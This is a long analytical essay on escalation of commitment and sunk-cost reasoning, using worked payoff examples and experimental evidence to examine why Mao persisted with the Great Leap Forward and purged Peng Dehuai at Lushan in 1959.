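# Why authoritarian rulers persist with failing policies: escalation of commitment and ideological self-justification

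## Telling escalation of commitment from reasonable persistence

Authoritarian rulers sometimes learn that a policy is failing and respond by pressing it harder. The best-known case is Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise farm and steel output by mass mobilisation. In the summer of 1959, Chinese Communist Party leaders met at Lushan to review the campaign. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter criticising how it had gone. Mao purged Peng and renewed the campaign, and a catastrophic famine followed. His response is puzzling because he wanted more grain and steel, yet he treated bad news about their production as a reason to continue.

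Psychologists, economists and management scholars use the term *escalation of commitment* for putting more into a course of action after evidence that it is failing, when stopping would serve its stated aims better. The last condition excludes the many people who are right to press on after bad news. Two related terms are *sunk cost*, which is what someone has already spent and cannot recover whatever they decide next, and *self-justification*, which is defending a past decision in order to keep seeing oneself, or being seen, as competent and right. A ruler may escalate because of either, or for another reason such as fear of a coup, so escalation alone does not establish motive.

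### The forward-looking rule

Economists hold that a decision to continue should depend only on its future consequences. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) illustrates this with an example adapted from the economist Richard Thaler. Two friends have tickets to a football game. One won his in a radio contest and the other paid $12 for his. When a blizzard starts, the winner decides to stay home, but the buyer wants to go because he hates to waste the money. The $12 is gone whether or not he goes, so he should weigh only the pleasure of the game against three hours of freezing.

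The same reasoning works with numbers. Take a project that has already cost 100. Finishing it costs another 40, and if it works it returns 90. Write *p* for the chance that it works. Measured against stopping, which is worth 0, continuing is worth

*p* × 90 − 40

At a 50% chance of success, continuing is worth 0.5 × 90 − 40 = +5, so it makes sense to finish. If bad news then lowers the chance to 30%, continuing is worth 0.3 × 90 − 40 = −13, and it makes sense to stop. Neither calculation includes the 100 already spent. The break-even chance of success is 40/90, or about 44%.

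At 50%, finishing the project is the right decision even though it will lose 95 overall on average, because stopping loses 100. A policy's disastrous total losses therefore don't by themselves show that the last stage was a mistake, since the only mistake may have been starting it.

Valuing stopping at zero can also be wrong, because a government that stops one policy frees labour, money and grain for another. If the next best use of the 40 would return 50, continuing has to beat +10, so even the project with a 50% chance fails the test. Critics of a failing policy often lose this part of the argument because they have no worked-out alternative to compare with it.

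### When bad news justifies a trial

So far the ruler has had two choices, and usually there is a third. Suppose that a trial costing 5 would settle whether the project works. He runs it, goes ahead only if it succeeds, and otherwise keeps the 40. At a 30% chance of success this plan is worth

0.3 × (90 − 40) − 5 = 10

So a pilot is still well worth running after the same news that makes full-scale continuation a mistake, at −13. Even at 50%, the pilot is the better choice, at +20 against +5 for going straight ahead. A persistent ruler's most respectable defence is probably *option value*, the economists' term for the extra value of being able to wait and learn before deciding.

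But the trial is valuable only because the ruler can stop if the result is bad. A ruler who runs the pilot and then carries on whatever the result gets −13 − 5 = −18, which is worse than never having run it. He also gets −18 if he is willing to stop but frightened officials always report success. Saying that a ruler was "still experimenting" is therefore a good defence only if some result would have made him stop and somebody was willing to report it to him.

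McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) develop the point about options in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, in passages that the pseudonymous writer Gwern quotes at length in an online literature review, *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*. One of their examples is American nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, when many utilities were slow to give up reactors that looked uneconomic. Public service commissions later refused to let many of these utilities recover even part of the construction costs. McAfee and colleagues argue that shutting a reactor means dismantling or entombing it, that restarting is extremely expensive, and that energy prices were swinging widely. A plant that lost money one year might therefore have been worth keeping in case prices rose. They add that a large loss can lead a rational investor to infer that returns vary a lot, and options tend to be worth more when returns vary.

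The option-value argument for persisting applies much better to a reactor than to a farming campaign. A government can usually restart a campaign after suspending it for a season, but it cannot undo deaths from starvation if the campaign continues. Where continuing causes the irreversible harm, option value is a reason to stop.

### What the experiments found

Much of the case that people break the forward-looking rule goes back to Arkes and Blumer, whose best evidence is a field experiment on the first 60 people who came to the window to buy season tickets for Ohio University Theater's 1982–83 season. After each customer asked for a season ticket, the seller charged the full $15, $2 less or $7 less, following a random order fixed beforehand. The seller explained the discounts as a promotion. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who had bought as couples, since couples decide together whether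 to go. That left 18 full-price buyers, 19 with the small discount and 17 with the large one. Colour-coded stubs showed how many tickets each group used.

Full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets each over the first five plays, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 for the two discount groups. The difference disappeared over the last five plays, when full-price buyers used 2.28 tickets and those with the large discount used 2.18.

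The theatre study's great strength is its random prices. Ordinarily, people who pay more for something usually expected more from it, so even a perfectly rational buyer will seem to be influenced by money already spent. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, raise this worry about field experiments in general. The theatre study seems largely free of it, because the customers had asked for their tickets before they heard the price.

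The evidence for this result is rather weak. Arkes and Blumer used one-sided tests for the first half of the season, and the differences would not have been significant in the usual two-sided tests. Over the whole season, price made no significant difference. A $7 discount also did not lower attendance noticeably more than a $2 discount, though it should have if the amount sunk were what mattered. Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues reviewed this evidence in *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy* (2007). In an earlier version, quoted by Gwern, they said they knew of no replication.

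Arkes and Blumer found far bigger effects with questionnaires. In one, respondents imagined being president of an airline company and deciding whether to spend a last $1 million on a plane that radar cannot detect, just after a competitor had begun selling a faster and cheaper one. When told the project was already 90% complete, 41 of 48 respondents chose to spend the money. When nothing had yet been spent, 10 of 60 did. Being nearly finished doesn't seem to make an unwanted plane more valuable. However, readers can infer something from "90% complete" about how safe the remaining work is, as well as about past spending, and Gwern's review lists several experiments in which closeness to completion mattered more than the sum spent.

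In a follow-up that is more useful for judging rulers, Arkes and Blumer asked new respondents to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Those told of the earlier spending put it at 41% on average, and the others at 34%. Knowing about past spending had apparently raised the estimate of *p*. In the worked example above, a shift of that size is enough to change the decision, because continuing is worth −4 at 40% and about +2 at 47%. A ruler can follow the forward-looking rule exactly and still escalate if his past commitment has inflated his estimate of the odds. His statement that he thought success likely is therefore weak evidence that he was being reasonable.

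Experiments with real stakes have since given mixed results. In one that found a sunk cost effect, Jessup, Assaad and Wick (2018, *Why choose wisely if you have already paid?*) had people bet on a wheel with one colour covering 40% of the area and two covering 30% each. All three colours paid the same, so the largest was always the right choice. People who played free chose it 82% of the time, and people who had paid €0.50 for each spin chose it 64% of the time. Only nine people were in the free group, but a second study with 77 subjects and more even groups found the effect again. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), in which subjects earned a lottery through real work, also reports behaviour consistent with a sunk cost effect. *Revisiting the psychology of waste* (Zhu and Feldman, 2025) repeated three older studies of the wish to avoid waste, which Arkes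 and Blumer had proposed as the motive behind the sunk cost effect, and reports that two of them replicated.

Other studies have failed to find the effect. Friedman and colleagues built a computer game in which players dig for treasure on an island and can pay to move to another. If sunk costs mattered, players would stay longer on islands that had cost more to reach, but Baliga and Ely describe the results as mostly inconclusive. *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020) found no standard sunk cost bias in a two-stage investment task. In two African studies described in Gwern's review, households that had paid for insecticide-treated bed nets used them no more than households that got them free. In one of these studies, the same households honoured sunk costs only when answering hypothetical questions.

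That contrast between what people say and what they do appears throughout the field. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, a recent preprint, calls the sunk cost effect well documented in surveys but the behavioural evidence "limited and inconsistent". Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, call the effect "empirically elusive" and suspect that giving discounts, as the theatre did, may be a poor way to produce it. Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) are more confident about economic decisions, for which they consider the effect well documented, but they consider the evidence for mental effort mixed.

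None of these subjects was running a country, and most were playing for small sums. People seem to take sunk costs into account in some settings, but not universally. Explaining a ruler's persistence by what he had already spent therefore requires evidence from his own case. Personal responsibility may matter more than spending as such. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students put more money into a failing option if they felt responsible for choosing it.

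### When the past is worth consulting

Some also argue that attending to sunk costs is often sensible. Baliga and Ely make this argument most carefully, starting from the observation that people may remember what they spent better than why they spent it.

In their model, an investor sees a project's expected value, *X*, and the cost of starting it. If he starts, he later learns the cost of finishing. If he remembers *X*, he should follow the forward-looking rule and finish whenever the finishing cost is no more than *X*, regardless of what he paid to start. If he has forgotten *X* but remembers the starting cost, he can use it to estimate *X*, because he would not have paid a high price unless *X* had looked high. He should then finish whenever the finishing cost is below the average *X* of all the projects he would have started at that price. That average rises with the price, so the more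 he paid to start, the more he should be willing to pay to finish.

Baliga and Ely call this the Concorde effect, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding even though they knew it would not pay. The model can also produce the opposite, which they call the pro-rata effect. If high early costs suggest low profits later, past spending becomes a reason to quit.

They tested the idea on 100 MBA students. Each project was worth 7 or 12, cost 1 or 6 to start, and cost 1 or 10 to finish, with each amount equally likely. The students made all 20 starting decisions before any finishing decisions, so they could hardly remember a project's value by the time they came back to it. The screen showed the starting cost and two numbers, one of which was the value. A student who had paid 6 could work out that the value must be 12, because a project worth 7 could at best have broken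 even. A student who had paid 1 could not infer the value, and the average of 7 and 12 is 9.5, too little to justify a finishing cost of 10.

The interesting cases are those with the high finishing cost.

| What the student could see | Finished after paying 1 to start | Finished after paying 6 to start |
|---|---|---|
| Value certainly 12 | 90% | 58% |
| Value either 7 or 12 | 34% | 43% |

In the first row everyone should have finished, since 12 is more than 10. Many of those who had paid 6 quit anyway, apparently because they added the old 6 to the new 10. This is the reverse of the usual sunk cost error, since they gave up too soon rather than persisting too long. In the second row the gap reverses, as the memory theory predicts. The nine-point difference in that row is not statistically significant on its own, but the 41-point swing between the rows is. The model also implies that students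 who had paid 6 should always have finished, and more than half of them did not, so the theory explains a tendency but leaves a lot of behaviour unexplained.

Limited memory is a better excuse for a ruler who inherited a policy than for one who started it. Baliga told Quartz that limited memory is a bigger problem in organisations than in individuals, because costs on a balance sheet are easier to keep track of than strategic vision. His paper with Ely gives the example of Lou Gerstner, who took over IBM in 1993 and at first kept to the restructuring plan of his much-criticised predecessor. A minister who inherits a half-built dam and no files may reasonably presume that somebody had a reason for building it. A ruler who launched a campaign eighteen months ago cannot easily claim to have forgotten why. Past spending may show what the planners once hoped, but even if their reasons were good,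 they predate the bad harvests and do not cancel that evidence.

McAfee and colleagues offer three further reasons to take past spending into account: information, limited means and reputation. Past spending helps predict how much work remains, unless the chance of completing the project with the next unit of money never changes, which they regard as a rather special case. A firm that has spent most of its budget can no longer afford to switch to a rival project. In a joint venture, partners put in more at the start if they expect one another to see it through, so a reputation for finishing projects is valuable.

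These points all seem right, but they don't make the 100 a reason in itself to continue. Information from the past changes the estimate of *p* or of the remaining cost, an empty treasury changes the value of stopping, and a reputation adds to the return. A defender of a policy has an argument if they can say which of these quantities the past has changed and roughly by how much, but not if they say only that the country has given too much to turn back.

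McAfee and colleagues also point to people who succeeded by refusing to quit, among them Columbus, who sailed on when many of his crew wanted to turn back, and Jeff Bezos, who kept Amazon going through losses of $1.4 billion. These examples don't show how often such persistence succeeds, because nobody keeps a comparable list of people who persisted and failed.

### Whose payoff

Of these grounds, reputation needs the most care with rulers, because protecting a person's reputation may benefit that person without benefiting others. The philosopher Ryan Doody argues that a person can reasonably honour sunk costs so that others can tell a story about them in which their past choices do not look like misfortunes, which helps them seem a desirable teammate. That may well be reasonable for the person, but it is less obviously good for the team, which might want to know about those misfortunes.

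The worked example shows how continuing a policy can be worse for the country but better for the ruler. At a 30% chance of success, the country's expected payoff is −13 from continuing and 0 from stopping. Suppose the ruler cares about the country's payoff exactly as much as he should, but openly abandoning the policy would also lose him authority worth 20 to him, his *cost of reversal*. Stopping is now worth −20 to him and continuing −13, so he continues. He has made no error of reasoning, and he need not be callous or deceived about the odds. A ruler whose survival in office depends on the policy may go further and prefer a long shot to a safe defeat, a pattern political scientists call the gamble for resurrection.

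Gwern argues that the Concorde project continued because at each stage some coalition of politicians and bureaucrats found it in their own interest to keep going, not simply because two nations miscalculated. British officials privately thought it a commercial disaster. Gwern also finds it surprisingly hard to name serious, clear-cut cases of the sunk cost fallacy outside government. McAfee and colleagues likewise think that wanting to seem capable explains much of why politicians in particular seem to act on sunk costs.

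A study by McNamara and colleagues (2002), which the review quotes, shows the mechanism at a bank. The bank tried to stop its officers from lending more to failing borrowers by monitoring the officers more closely, or giving the decision to someone else, once they downgraded a borrower. Officers facing that threat became more likely to leave a weakening borrower's rating too high, and lending to such borrowers then grew by over 30% on average. This looks like escalation from the bank's side, but keeping the rating high let an officer avoid the added scrutiny. Gwern judges that the bank's reform still did more good than harm overall.

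Calling a ruler's persistence "unreasonable" can thus mean that he chose badly given the stated aims of his policy, which is what the definition of escalation requires, or that he chose badly given his own interests. A ruler who knows the odds but is afraid to retreat may be unreasonable only in the first sense. Better statistics will do little to change his course, though they might help a ruler who has misjudged the odds.

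A verdict on a particular ruler therefore rests on several separate findings, and evidence for one of them seldom settles the next.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the ruler know, and when? | Dated reports, letters and minutes that reached him before the decision, and signs that he believed them |
| Would stopping have served the policy's aims better? | The costs still to come, the odds as they looked at the time, and the alternatives open to him, including a trial or a partial retreat |
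| Did self-justification drive him? | Whether he clung to his own failures more than to inherited ones, and whether he defended the policy in private as well as in public |
| Did the cost of reversal drive him? | Rivals able to exploit an admission of failure, and whether he eased off when he could do so quietly |
| Did doctrine drive him? | Whether he or his party would have accepted any result as evidence against the policy |
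| What did silencing critics add? | Reporting and policy before and after the purge, compared with places where critics suffered less |
| What ended it? | The order of events: new information, exhausted resources, pressure from colleagues, or a change of ruler |

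## Establishing what the ruler knew: Mao before and at Lushan

Many of Mao's remarks at closed meetings later leaked or survived in provincial archives, so his persistence is easier to examine than most dictators'. By the time Peng Dehuai criticised the Great Leap Forward in July 1959, Mao had known for about eight months that its methods were killing people. He also said the party had largely corrected the problem. Historians disagree about how far he believed this and why he turned on Peng.

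### The Leap and its grain

China's first five-year plan followed the Soviet model. Industry grew quickly, but farming did not produce the surplus needed to sustain that growth. According to *Between Two Plenums* (Joffe, 1975), the leadership did not want to divert money from industry to the farms or squeeze the peasants as hard as Stalin had, so it decided to rely on China's enormous labour force instead. From the spring of 1958, officials mobilised villagers for huge labour-intensive projects and merged their cooperatives into *people's communes*. Members ate in communal canteens, which were meant to free labour and save materials. Across the country, people smelted iron in small "backyard" furnaces.

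Bad planning led to deaths through procurement, the state's compulsory purchase of grain. Since late 1953 peasants had been allowed to sell grain only to the state. According to official figures given by the journalist Yang Jisheng (2008) in *大躍進中的糧食問題* ("The grain problem in the Great Leap Forward"), gross procurement was 26% to 32% of the harvest in the five years before the Leap. In the four of those years with resale figures, the state sold 39% to 49% of the grain it had procured back to the countryside, so net procurement was only about 13% to 17% of the harvest.

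How much grain the state could safely take depended on the size of the harvest, and in 1958 the leadership badly misjudged it. On 8 June the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, reported a wheat yield equivalent to 15 tonnes a hectare. By 30 June it was reporting 38. Yang blames these invented yields on both Mao, who had asked in March for dozens of examples of bumper harvests to win people over, and the officials below him who supplied them. In November two senior agricultural officials told Mao that the year's grain harvest was about 425 million tonnes, a figure the provinces had already reduced to allow for boasting. The government published a figure of 375 million, but later put the harvest at 200 million. Over the 1958–59 grain year the state took about a fifth more grain than the year before, although the harvest had barely grown.

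### What reached Mao before Lushan

In April 1958, before the Leap was fully under way, the Central Committee's General Office circulated a summary of telephone reports describing food shortages in 16 provinces and regions, with 1.3 million people short of food in Anhui alone. Bernstein (2013) discusses this document in a review of *The Great Famine in China, 1958–1962*, a collection edited by the historian Zhou Xun. Harvest claims that summer suggested plenty instead, and Mao seems to have believed them. Visiting a county in Hebei in August, he asked what people would do with so much grain. His secretary Li Rui later asked why he had been so credulous. By Li's account, which Yang cites, Mao answered that he had read an article by Qian Xuesen, China's most famous rocket scientist, who had calculated from the energy in sunlight that yields could rise more than twentyfold.

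The optimism did not last through the autumn. In October, according to the chronology in Zhou's collection, Mao expressed concern that 40,000 people had starved to death in Yunnan. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein, 2006) describes how, late that autumn, he strongly condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest, which had led to epidemics, starvation and deaths. He said officials pursued production at the expense of people's livelihood because they were afraid of being called rightists. Mao demanded that they stop the abuses, but he would not accept that only abandoning the Leap would end them.

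This is probably the most important entry in the chronology, because it shows that Mao had identified, before Lushan, how political pressure on officials led to deaths.

A partial retreat began in December, when a Central Committee meeting at Wuhan moderated some of the excesses. At Zhengzhou in late February and early March 1959, Mao moved the ownership of most property back down from the communes to the smaller units inside them, and communes had to return what they had seized. In *Intra Party Correspondence* (1959), a letter of 29 April to officials at every level down to the production team, he told them to base output targets on what was practical and to ignore instructions from above that were not.

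But the retreat did not extend to grain collection, because Mao still thought the grain existed. The Wuhan meeting resolved that China had too much farmland and could, over some years, cut the area under crops to about a third. If the harvest had been that good and the state still could not collect its quota, someone had to be hiding the difference. In January a Guangdong party secretary, Zhao Ziyang, reported that one county had found 35,000 tonnes of hidden grain and that the apparent shortage there was entirely false. Mao endorsed the report on 22 February and called concealment a nationwide problem. Six days later he wrote an approving note on an article from Anhui, where people were already starving, which attributed the province's problem to attitudes rather than a lack of grain.

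Yang says peasants did hide some grain, though not much. Mao explained this more humanely than many officials did. He thought peasants hid grain because the communes had taken their property, and he concluded that fairer ownership rules would bring it out. Lower officials searched houses and beat people instead. The belief that peasants were hiding grain also made it very hard for bad news to get through, because a village reporting that it had no food looked like a village that was good at hiding it.

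### Shanghai, March 1959

On 25 March, at a party conference in Shanghai, Mao interrupted a report on procurement by Li Xiannian, the Politburo member in charge of trade. He called some of the shortfalls "terrible" and told every province to copy Henan, which had acted first. He said peasants would not rebel as long as procurement stayed below a third of the harvest.

The historian Frank Dikötter obtained the minutes from an archive in Gansu, and the Wilson Center has scans online as *Mao Zedong's Remarks at the March 25, 1959, Meeting in Shanghai*. In *Key Arguments*, a summary of his book on the famine, Dikötter treats the remark about a third as an order to take much more than ever before. That reading is doubtful if Mao meant gross procurement, which had already reached 32% in 1954–55. If he meant net procurement, a third was about double the previous peak. Bernstein notes that Mao did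 not say which he meant. The amount also depends on which harvest he had in mind, since a third of the published 1958 figure was more than 60% of the grain peasants had actually grown.

At the same conference Mao made the remark that historians have argued about most. He said that in a shortage it was "better to let half the people die" and feed the rest properly. Dikötter cites it to argue that in most cases the party knew very well that it was starving people. Bernstein reads it as hyperbole, like Mao's casual talk of losing half the population in a nuclear war, and points out that Mao worried about real deaths both before and after the meeting. Mao may instead have been arguing for concentrating materials on fewer projects. In the sentence just before, he had said that distributing resources evenly would ruin the Leap, and the archive's summary describes his remarks as being about industry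 as well as agriculture.

Bernstein's reading fits the other documents better, but it does not make the remark harmless. Soon afterwards someone put up a poster in Shandong saying that Chairman Mao had ordered half the population to starve, and Bernstein thinks such talk may well have led officials to push procurement to lethal extremes.

Dikötter also argues that the state's overestimate of the harvest explains, at most, part of what happened in the autumn of 1958. The February documents suggest that the overestimate still mattered after that, unless Mao's notes to his own officials misstated what he believed.

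On April 9 the State Council's secretariat sent Mao a table showing 25.17 million people without food in fifteen provinces. A history of the famine excerpted by The Concord Review (2025) recounts that Mao asked the fifteen provincial secretaries to deal with the matter promptly, and that he took it for a temporary crisis of about two months. He had some reason to think so, since food often runs short in rural China in spring, when the old harvest is nearly gone and the new one is still green.

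If Mao really expected only two bad months, however, relief would have required little grain. Yang quotes a later investigation that treated 17.5 kilograms of unprocessed grain per person per month as a meagre ration. Feeding 25.17 million people at that rate for two months would have taken about 0.9 million tonnes, less than 4% of what the state had in its granaries that April. The granaries also had to supply the cities until the summer harvest, but the government could have spared that much. In 1959 it exported more than 4 million tonnes of grain, a record.

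### From correction to attack

The leaders who began meeting at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi, on 2 July expected more correction. Li Rui recalled forty years later in Time's *No Dissent* that the atmosphere was upbeat, that Mao had written poems for senior colleagues, and that he had expected the Central Committee to amend the radical policies. Mao set the tone by saying that the achievements were great, there were quite a lot of problems, and the future was bright. Participants talked in informal groups called "meetings of immortals". The meeting seems to have been heading for a quiet end. In Li (1989), *Lushan meeting factual record*, which draws on his own experience and on party documents, the chapter on the conference's agreed minutes comes before the one on Peng's letter.

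Peng Dehuai was defence minister, a marshal and a Politburo member. His letter of 14 July was mild in form. According to Joffe, who quotes it at length, Peng called himself a simple man with no tact and asked Mao to correct him. He wrote that the Leap's achievements were beyond doubt, that the communes were of great significance, and that the confusion over who owned what was basically over. He also wrote that some construction had been too hasty and that the small furnaces had wasted materials and labour. He complained of a habit of exaggeration and of "petty-bourgeois fanaticism", and said that putting politics in command was no substitute for economic principles. He described Mao's own policies as sound, but said that most leading comrades, himself included, had failed to appreciate them. He advised against investigating who was personally responsible.

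His private view was harsher. Joffe reports that Peng told Red Guard interrogators during the Cultural Revolution that the Leap's losses had outweighed its gains. At meetings before he wrote the letter, he had said that the party set up the communes too soon and should have tested them for a year. A trial of that kind makes it reasonable to continue after bad news.

The letter gave Mao very little new information. In the passages Joffe quotes, Peng wrote of shortages and of people demanding a change, but not of deaths, and Mao had already received worse news in April. Mao had himself condemned much of what Peng complained about. What was new was that a senior colleague was presenting these failings together as a judgement on the Leap.

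It matters who circulated the letter, because a man who lobbies his colleagues looks more like a challenger than one who writes privately to his leader. According to Joffe (1975), Peng distributed copies at the conference. According to the introduction to the letter in a later documentary collection (Peng 1959), Mao circulated it among the top leaders, and this is now the usual account. The discussion groups then considered the letter. Zhang Wentian, a deputy foreign minister who had once led the party, supported Peng's criticisms in a speech. Huang Kecheng, the army's chief of staff, and Zhou Xiaozhou, the party secretary of Hunan, also sided with Peng.

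### The speech of 23 July

Mao replied nine days after the letter. His *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (1959) needs to be read with some care, because the party did not publish it. Texts of this kind come from unofficial collections known as *Wansui* ("Long Live"), which circulated during the Cultural Revolution. Mao's *Selected Works* (2020) reports that translators had worked from differing versions of these collections, with some documents run together and others split. In the Lushan speech, several names appear only as X's, and a sum of money is missing. The translator had to add a "not" to one sentence, because the printed Chinese said the opposite of what Mao's argument required. An interpretation that depends on a single word is therefore unsafe, but Mao made his main points several times.

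Mao accepted much of the blame. He said that he was mainly responsible for 1958 and 1959 and that his colleagues should take him to task. He said the target of 10.7 million tons of steel had been his idea, and that it had sent 90 million people "into battle" and resulted in a "great catastrophe". He compared himself to the inventor of burial puppets, who proverbially deserves to have no descendants, and mentioned that one of his sons had been killed and another had gone mad.

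This admission is hard to reconcile with the idea that Mao could not bear to admit a mistake. But he also said that anyone who had agreed with the steel target should share the blame, that the planners had stopped planning, and that Marx had been impatient too. He may have confessed early to blunt his critics. His confession was also mainly about steel. When he described the hardships of the spring, he spoke of too few vegetables, no soap and a shortage of hair-grips. He did not mention starvation, although the report on 25 million people without food had come three and a half months earlier.

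Mao called the Leap as a whole "only a partial failure". He said the party had suffered heavy losses, but the people had learned a lesson. He had just cited the Paris Commune of 1871, which Marx supported even though he expected it to fail, and which Mao said was not worthwhile economically. If a campaign can be worthwhile for what it teaches, a poor harvest is weaker evidence against it. Mao also said that communes had stopped seizing peasants' property within about a month that spring, and took this as proof that the party was "great, just and correct". These passages suggest that he either sincerely believed the problem was closer to solved than it was, or found it convenient to say so.

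Mao seemed surprisingly willing to let parts of the Leap fail. He would be content if a third of the canteens survived, and he thought it was good that half had already closed. He also said that badly run communes should be allowed to collapse if they had to.

Mao was more worried about publicity. China had about 700,000 production brigades, and he said that if the newspapers printed one error from each, the state would collapse and the people would rise up. He admitted that he was exaggerating and that nobody present wanted this to happen, but his point was that the party could lose power if it openly admitted failure. That is a different reason for silence from believing that the policy worked. He added that if the government fell and deserved to, he would go to the countryside and raise another army if the People's Liberation Army refused to follow him, though he thought it would follow.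 The remark was serious because the defence minister was among his critics.

Mao's warning to the doubters was still fairly restrained. He told some comrades not to waver, and said that they were not rightists but had come within thirty kilometres of the rightists. He examined their phrasing for signs of where they stood, and complained that people now mentioned the Leap's losses before its gains. He also offered them a way back by praising Premier Zhou Enlai for standing firm now after wavering in 1956–57. But he said he had always attacked those who attacked him, though he had learned to listen for a week or two first.

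### The August plenum

The tone hardened over the next ten days. The Politburo's Standing Committee, the party's innermost group, met on 31 July and 1 August, and the full Central Committee met from 2 to 16 August. On the first day of the full meeting, Mao called the high production targets an idol that the party had set up to worship and now had to break (*Talk At The 8th Plenary Session*, 1959). But he also said that exaggeration and the seizing of property had ended, that the errors of the Left had been corrected, and that the problem now was the Right, which was making a "frantic attack" on the party. He also warned of a split.

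So Mao was still aware of the production figures. He was cutting the targets while attacking the people who said they had been too high. He now accused these critics of continuing to demand corrections after they had been made.

On the same day, Mao wrote to Zhang Wentian that Zhang had relapsed into an old illness, a kind of political malaria. On 5 August, in his *Comment On A Report*, Mao praised a brigade in Hunan for reopening dozens of canteens it had closed, and drew the lesson that one should never bow to any difficulty. Thirteen days earlier he had been willing to let two thirds of the canteens close, and he had received no run of good news about them since.

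Meanwhile the plenum accused Peng and his supporters of forming a "military club", and its resolution condemned them as a right-opportunist, anti-party clique. *Right opportunism* was the party's label for the alleged political error of those who doubted the Leap. On the closing day Mao drafted *On Inner-Party Struggle*, about the group by then officially named after Peng Dehuai, Huang Kecheng, Zhang Wentian and Zhou Xiaozhou. In it he still allowed that nearly all comrades who erred could change, but all four men lost their posts.

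### Why he turned

Bernstein's 2006 article, subtitled *A Study in Wilfulness*, argues that Mao had learned from the first radical phase how much such a campaign harmed the peasants, should have known that reviving it would do as much harm or more, and ignored the lesson in pursuit of extreme ideological and developmental goals. The evidence from late 1958 supports this strongly. Mao had identified fear of the rightist label as a cause of deaths, yet at Lushan he launched a new campaign against rightists. Even if he believed that officials had since stopped exaggerating, he had every reason to expect that fear would make them start again. But showing that Mao should have known is weaker than showing that he knew, and wilfulness does not explain the timing very well, because Mao was no less ambitious in the spring of 1959, when he was reining the Leap in.

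The timing makes more sense if Mao felt challenged, as Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun, two historians of elite politics in this period, have argued. He arrived ready to adjust policy and changed direction only after a senior colleague had criticised it and others had agreed. The remark about the army, the talk of a split, and his complaint on 23 July that people had been contradicting him one after another without naming him all fit this explanation. Peng's politeness doesn't count against it, since what matters is how Mao took the letter. It is harder to explain why Mao was still calling the critics middle-of-the-roaders on 23 July. Either his suspicion grew over the following days, or he had already made up his mind and was waiting to see who would defend Peng.

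This explanation is compatible with Bernstein's. Mao may have turned when he did because he felt challenged, and accepted the likely harm because he was wilful. Bernstein's point matters more for judging whether Mao was reasonable, because a personal affront does not make a policy more likely to succeed.

Others have seen a real struggle between factions. A CIA study called Lushan the second big factional struggle in the party, and Joffe describes a review of policy that quickly became a power struggle. Both depended on what outsiders could learn at the time. Joffe relied heavily on Red Guard publications, which were written to show that Mao's enemies had been plotting for years, though he checked them against other sources where he could. Even he found no conceivable reason for Peng to try to unseat Mao, and thought Peng wanted only a change of policy. In September Mao himself complained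 that the critics had not uttered a murmur at three earlier conferences and had only mumbled at Shanghai, which is odd behaviour for an organised opposition. Recent work has made historians warier of such stories. Torigian (2026), in *Did Peng Zhen Rebel Against Mao?*, an essay on a new biography of another party leader, warns against expecting party officials to break ranks.

The historian Roderick MacFarquhar gives weight to Mao's suspicion that Peng was working with Moscow. The circumstances were suggestive, since Peng had toured the Soviet bloc that spring and in June the Soviet Union cancelled a secret agreement to share nuclear technology. According to Time's *Why Mao Was Mad*, Peng met the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Albania in May and secretly told him that he strongly opposed the communes, and Khrushchev encouraged him. Joffe considers some understanding between the two men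 possible but calls its nature speculative at best.

Sugita (2012), in *1962年の彭徳懐への外国内通批判に関して* ("On the 1962 charge that Peng Dehuai colluded with foreign powers"), went through the delegation's itinerary and found no evidence of collusion, and found that the charge became official only in 1962. Mao had already voiced the suspicion in September 1959. On 23 July, the closest he had come was saying that the party was under attack from inside and outside and that the Soviet Union opposed the communes. Suspicion of Moscow may have hardened him against Peng, but there is little sign that it started the quarrel.

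Joffe thinks a military dispute also played a part, with Peng speaking for professional officers who wanted Soviet weapons and a modern army, while Mao preferred self-reliance and a "people's war". Joffe concedes that the Chinese materials contain almost nothing about this. At a military conference in 1958, Peng had also backed Mao's emphasis on politics. Sugita notes that Xiao Ke, a general attacked that year for copying the Soviets too dogmatically, later accused Peng of the same fault.

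None of these documents shows directly what Mao thought. Almost all of them record what he said to people he was trying to move, and he may have chosen his confession on 23 July as carefully as his threats. The main inside witness, Li Rui, was purged for refusing to denounce Peng and published his account thirty years later. We can date what Mao was told and what he said about it. His notes on hidden grain are harder to interpret, because he could have written them whether he sincerely believed grain was being hidden or merely found the belief useful.

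## Testing for self-justification

The best-known psychological explanation of escalation is that people responsible for a failing decision put more into it because stopping would mean admitting they were wrong. Mao doesn't fit this explanation easily, because he took the blame at Lushan for the steel target and still renewed the campaign. Before deciding whether the motive applies to him, we need to know how strong the evidence for it is in ordinary people, and that evidence is weaker than the explanation's fame suggests.

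### From dissonance to the Big Muddy

The idea of self-justification comes from the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, which the psychologist Leon Festinger set out in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). Two beliefs are dissonant when one implies the opposite of the other. A man who wants a long life and believes that smoking will shorten it, but smokes two packs a day, experiences dissonance. Festinger argued that dissonance is unpleasant and that people try to reduce it. The smoker can quit, doubt the medical evidence, or adopt another belief that makes smoking seem sensible, such as that it keeps his weight down.

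In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith published the classic experiment on self-justification. Students spent an hour on tedious tasks such as turning pegs. The experimenters then paid some of them $1, and others $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun, a procedure psychologists call *induced compliance*. Those who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got $20. Festinger argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 was not, so the students who got $1 had to convince themselves that they had partly meant what they said.

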